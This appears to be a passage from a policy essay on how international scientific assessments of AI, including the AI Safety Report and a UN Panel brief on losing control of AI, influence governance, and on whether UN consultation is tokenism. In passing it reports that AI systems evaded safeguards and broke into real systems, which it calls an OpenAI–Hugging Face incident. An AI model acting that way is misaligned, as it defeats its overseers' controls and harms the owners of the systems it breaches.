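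People from countries with little power have used the same evidence internationally. In 2019, law students in Vanuatu began campaigning for the International Court of Justice to rule on states' climate duties. Vanuatu's government took up the idea and persuaded the General Assembly to request an opinion. In July 2025, the judges treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science and 1.5°C as the main temperature goal. Their opinion is also advisory, but lawyers can cite it in courts that issue binding orders.

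### Where the AI Safety Report has been useful

The AI Safety Report is much younger, and its documented uses are mostly in other people's reports and proposals. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) rely on it to argue for a treaty, citing it for the possibility of losing control of AI and for the lack of valid, reliable and comprehensive tests. They propose mandatory audits for any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. They also propose that a network of AI safety institutes be able to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

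The treaty proposal by Scholefield and colleagues also shows how users of an assessment can adopt only part of it. The 2025 AI Safety Report covered risks to jobs, the environment and global equality. The researchers acknowledge that these risks matter, but exclude them because the treaty proposals they reviewed don't directly apply to them. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but a data worker facing the job risks the report covered would find nothing about them in the proposed treaty.

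The AI Safety Report has an indirect link to a binding law in California. Experts advising the state's governor cited it in their June 2025 report on the most advanced AI models, and legislators drew on the experts' recommendations for SB 53. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But the experts cited many other sources, and California was already debating such a law before the first full AI Safety Report came out. The AI Safety Report may have made the case for the law easier to defend, but no clause is known to depend on it.

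The report's influence is harder to find at the summits it was timed for. Bommasani contrasts Kamala Harris, who said as vice president in 2023 that the American government wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", with her successor, JD Vance. In Paris in February 2025, weeks after the first full edition appeared, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An election had changed the American position, and the report did not reverse that change. Bommasani still considers the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He argues, however, that its writers mainly gather evidence and identify existing agreement, and that AI lacks a process like the IPCC's for reaching scientific consensus. Without one, a government that dislikes a finding can more easily claim that scientists are divided.

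### From the September brief to Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, two months after the UN Panel's brief on losing control of AI, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. He spoke at the end of a special summit in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados co-hosted. Guterres had held most of these ideas before the brief appeared, so the timing alone does not show that the brief led to the call.

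When the UN Secretary-General opened the Global Dialogue in July, he described the rapid spread of AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* records that he was already urging countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. On 16 September, five days before the brief, he called for a coordinated global effort to set up guardrails. He said the alarm came from people building AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

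On Monday 21 September, the day the brief came out, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an initiative by Norway and Finland. The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real systems, but did not mention the UN Panel. Their staff had presumably agreed the wording before the brief was public. Guterres welcomed the initiative (Emarat Al Youm, *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026).

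He proposed the risk management framework in his speech to the General Assembly on Tuesday, two months before Bridgetown. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter controls.

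The table compares four elements of the November call with the press release for the brief and with what others had already said.

| Element of Guterres's November call | Match in the press release for the brief | Who else had asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Common approaches to testing | None | Guterres in July; the Norway–Finland group; the company heads |
| Openness about serious incidents | Incident reporting, as in aviation | The Norway–Finland group; the company heads |
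| Independent evaluation and oversight | Independent scrutiny, as in aviation | The Norway–Finland group |
| Support so that every country can apply the measures | None | The Norway–Finland group |

The Norway–Finland group had already asked for all four, so Guterres could have made the same call if the UN Panel had published nothing. The incident probably prompted both the brief and the leaders' initiative. The brief may have influenced some of his language. In November he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, and the press release had earlier used aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. But aviation and medicine are common comparisons, unlike a 45% cut by 2030. Gill's office also coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, and he promoted the framework before the summit, so the same officials may have carried ideas between them.

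The use of the UN Panel's later brief on countries' AI capacity is easier to trace. In Bridgetown, Guterres cited its finding that countries can discover where AI systems fail or are unsafe by testing them in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A problem that affects the patient with mistranslated instructions therefore reached a summit through scientists rather than through a delegate from her language community. Guterres used the brief, but it may not have changed his proposal, since he already wanted to help countries build capacity.

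Accounts of Guterres's call differ. allAfrica, which carries the UN's own news report, quotes him as asking states to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) report that he wanted the framework within a year. Both can be accurate if he meant discussions to start soon and finish within a year. Before the call, Gill had explained that the framework would not be a treaty or regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

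The organisers of the Bridgetown summit had planned no negotiated outcome, and it ended with a non-binding call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The UN Panel's advice had thus contributed, at most, to further recommendations. States would still have to agree on the framework, and national authorities would have to apply it, before it could change which translation system a hospital buys.

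### What limits this influence

The United States can keep advice from becoming an international rule even if most other governments accept it. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also drew parallels with climate change (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). The comparison is discouraging for the UN Panel because the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice despite three decades of IPCC reports.

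American AI companies don't necessarily share their government's view of oversight. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the UN to ask for oversight that President Trump had just rejected (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Their companies could adopt many of the UN Panel's ideas without waiting for a law. But they compete with developers who might not, and an agreement that executives signed with Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

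Because a few companies make the main decisions about the most advanced models, the UN Panel has to persuade either those companies or someone with power over them. Governments that buy AI have some of that power. When Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked in Bridgetown whether her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she replied that this "has to be a condition of the sale". French president Emmanuel Macron suggested making access to markets conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. A company could do without sales to Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people. It would find it much harder to do without sales to the European Union, or to dozens of small countries that had agreed on the same purchasing conditions. The UN Panel could help such a group by describing which safeguards work, without prescribing any.

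Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions usually require a crisis. He contrasts ozone, where governments acted quickly and successfully, with climate, where scientists largely agree but action remains difficult. He thinks AI changes fast, with neither consensus nor much willingness among governments to coordinate. Leaders' responses to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident give some support to his point about crises, since the leaders cited an actual break-in. An assessment written before a crisis may be useful when one occurs, because governments in a hurry tend to use existing ideas.

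The IPCC also had more time than the UN Panel may get. It was 21 years old at the Copenhagen summit, and its authors had another six years after that to help the islands' case. States can reconsider the UN Panel's mandate from September 2027, after only one full annual report. Guterres, its most prominent advocate, leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities.

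### Whether consultation is only for show

The most serious objection to these bodies is that they may lend legitimacy to decisions made elsewhere. Companies decide when to release models, and the United States and China discuss incidents in private, but officials can point to the turnout in Geneva and the written submissions as evidence that people around the world were consulted. On this view, a charity does some harm by attending, because it spends money and staff time that could have gone into a lawsuit or a strike, and its name on the list of participants makes the outcome look fairer than it was.

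The American writer Sherry Arnstein made a similar argument about city planning in 1969. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism when people had no assurance that officials would act on their views. The Global Dialogue fits that description, since its co-chairs don't have to adopt or answer anything stakeholders propose. Many civil society demands also have no match in the Co-Chairs' Summary, as one would expect if this objection is right.

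Defenders can reply that people may use a recorded claim later, in places where they have more power. The small islands lost the argument in Copenhagen, but the promise of a review kept 1.5°C on the agenda until they could win more support. Dutch citizens went to court with a range of numbers that their government had treated as advice. But a record only makes it possible for someone to hold governments to account, and they regularly set aside IPCC findings. Gill therefore overstated the case when he said at the launch of the Preliminary Report that the realities it described were now on the record and "impossible to set aside".

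The reply also depends on what the record contains. The islands could return to a specific number with a date for reviewing it. A data workers' union would benefit from a similarly specific record, such as a published proposal to limit how long workers view violent images, along with the co-chairs' reason for leaving it out. A summary that merely mentions "multistakeholder engagement" would be of little use, because no judge or minister could tell from it what the workers had asked for or why.

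An independent observer could test the objection at the second Global Dialogue by listing stakeholders' specific proposals before consultations begin and recording which ones governments already support. Suppose there are 100 proposals, of which governments support 40. If the common understandings of May 2027 include 20 of those 40 and none of the other 60, governments could have produced the same text without consulting anyone. If the text also includes nine of the other 60, stakeholders probably changed the result.

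The list of what governments already planned to propose would have to be ready before the talks. A union that persuades a friendly delegation during the talks has had influence, but a later list would record its proposal as the government's. Someone should also judge in advance how much each proposal matters. A body that consults only for show might still accept nine changes to the wording of a preamble, but it would be unlikely to commit to testing medical translation in patients' own languages if no government had planned it. Successive drafts would help show when each change appeared.

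A poor result in 2027 would not refute the claim that the record may be useful later, but defenders could repeat that claim forever unless they said when they expected results. The Paris Agreement came six years after the islands' defeat in Copenhagen. If we allow the same time after the first Global Dialogue, then by July 2032 a court, parliament, regulator or group of negotiators should have used a claim that outsiders put on record there to change a decision. If none has, the objection will look much stronger.
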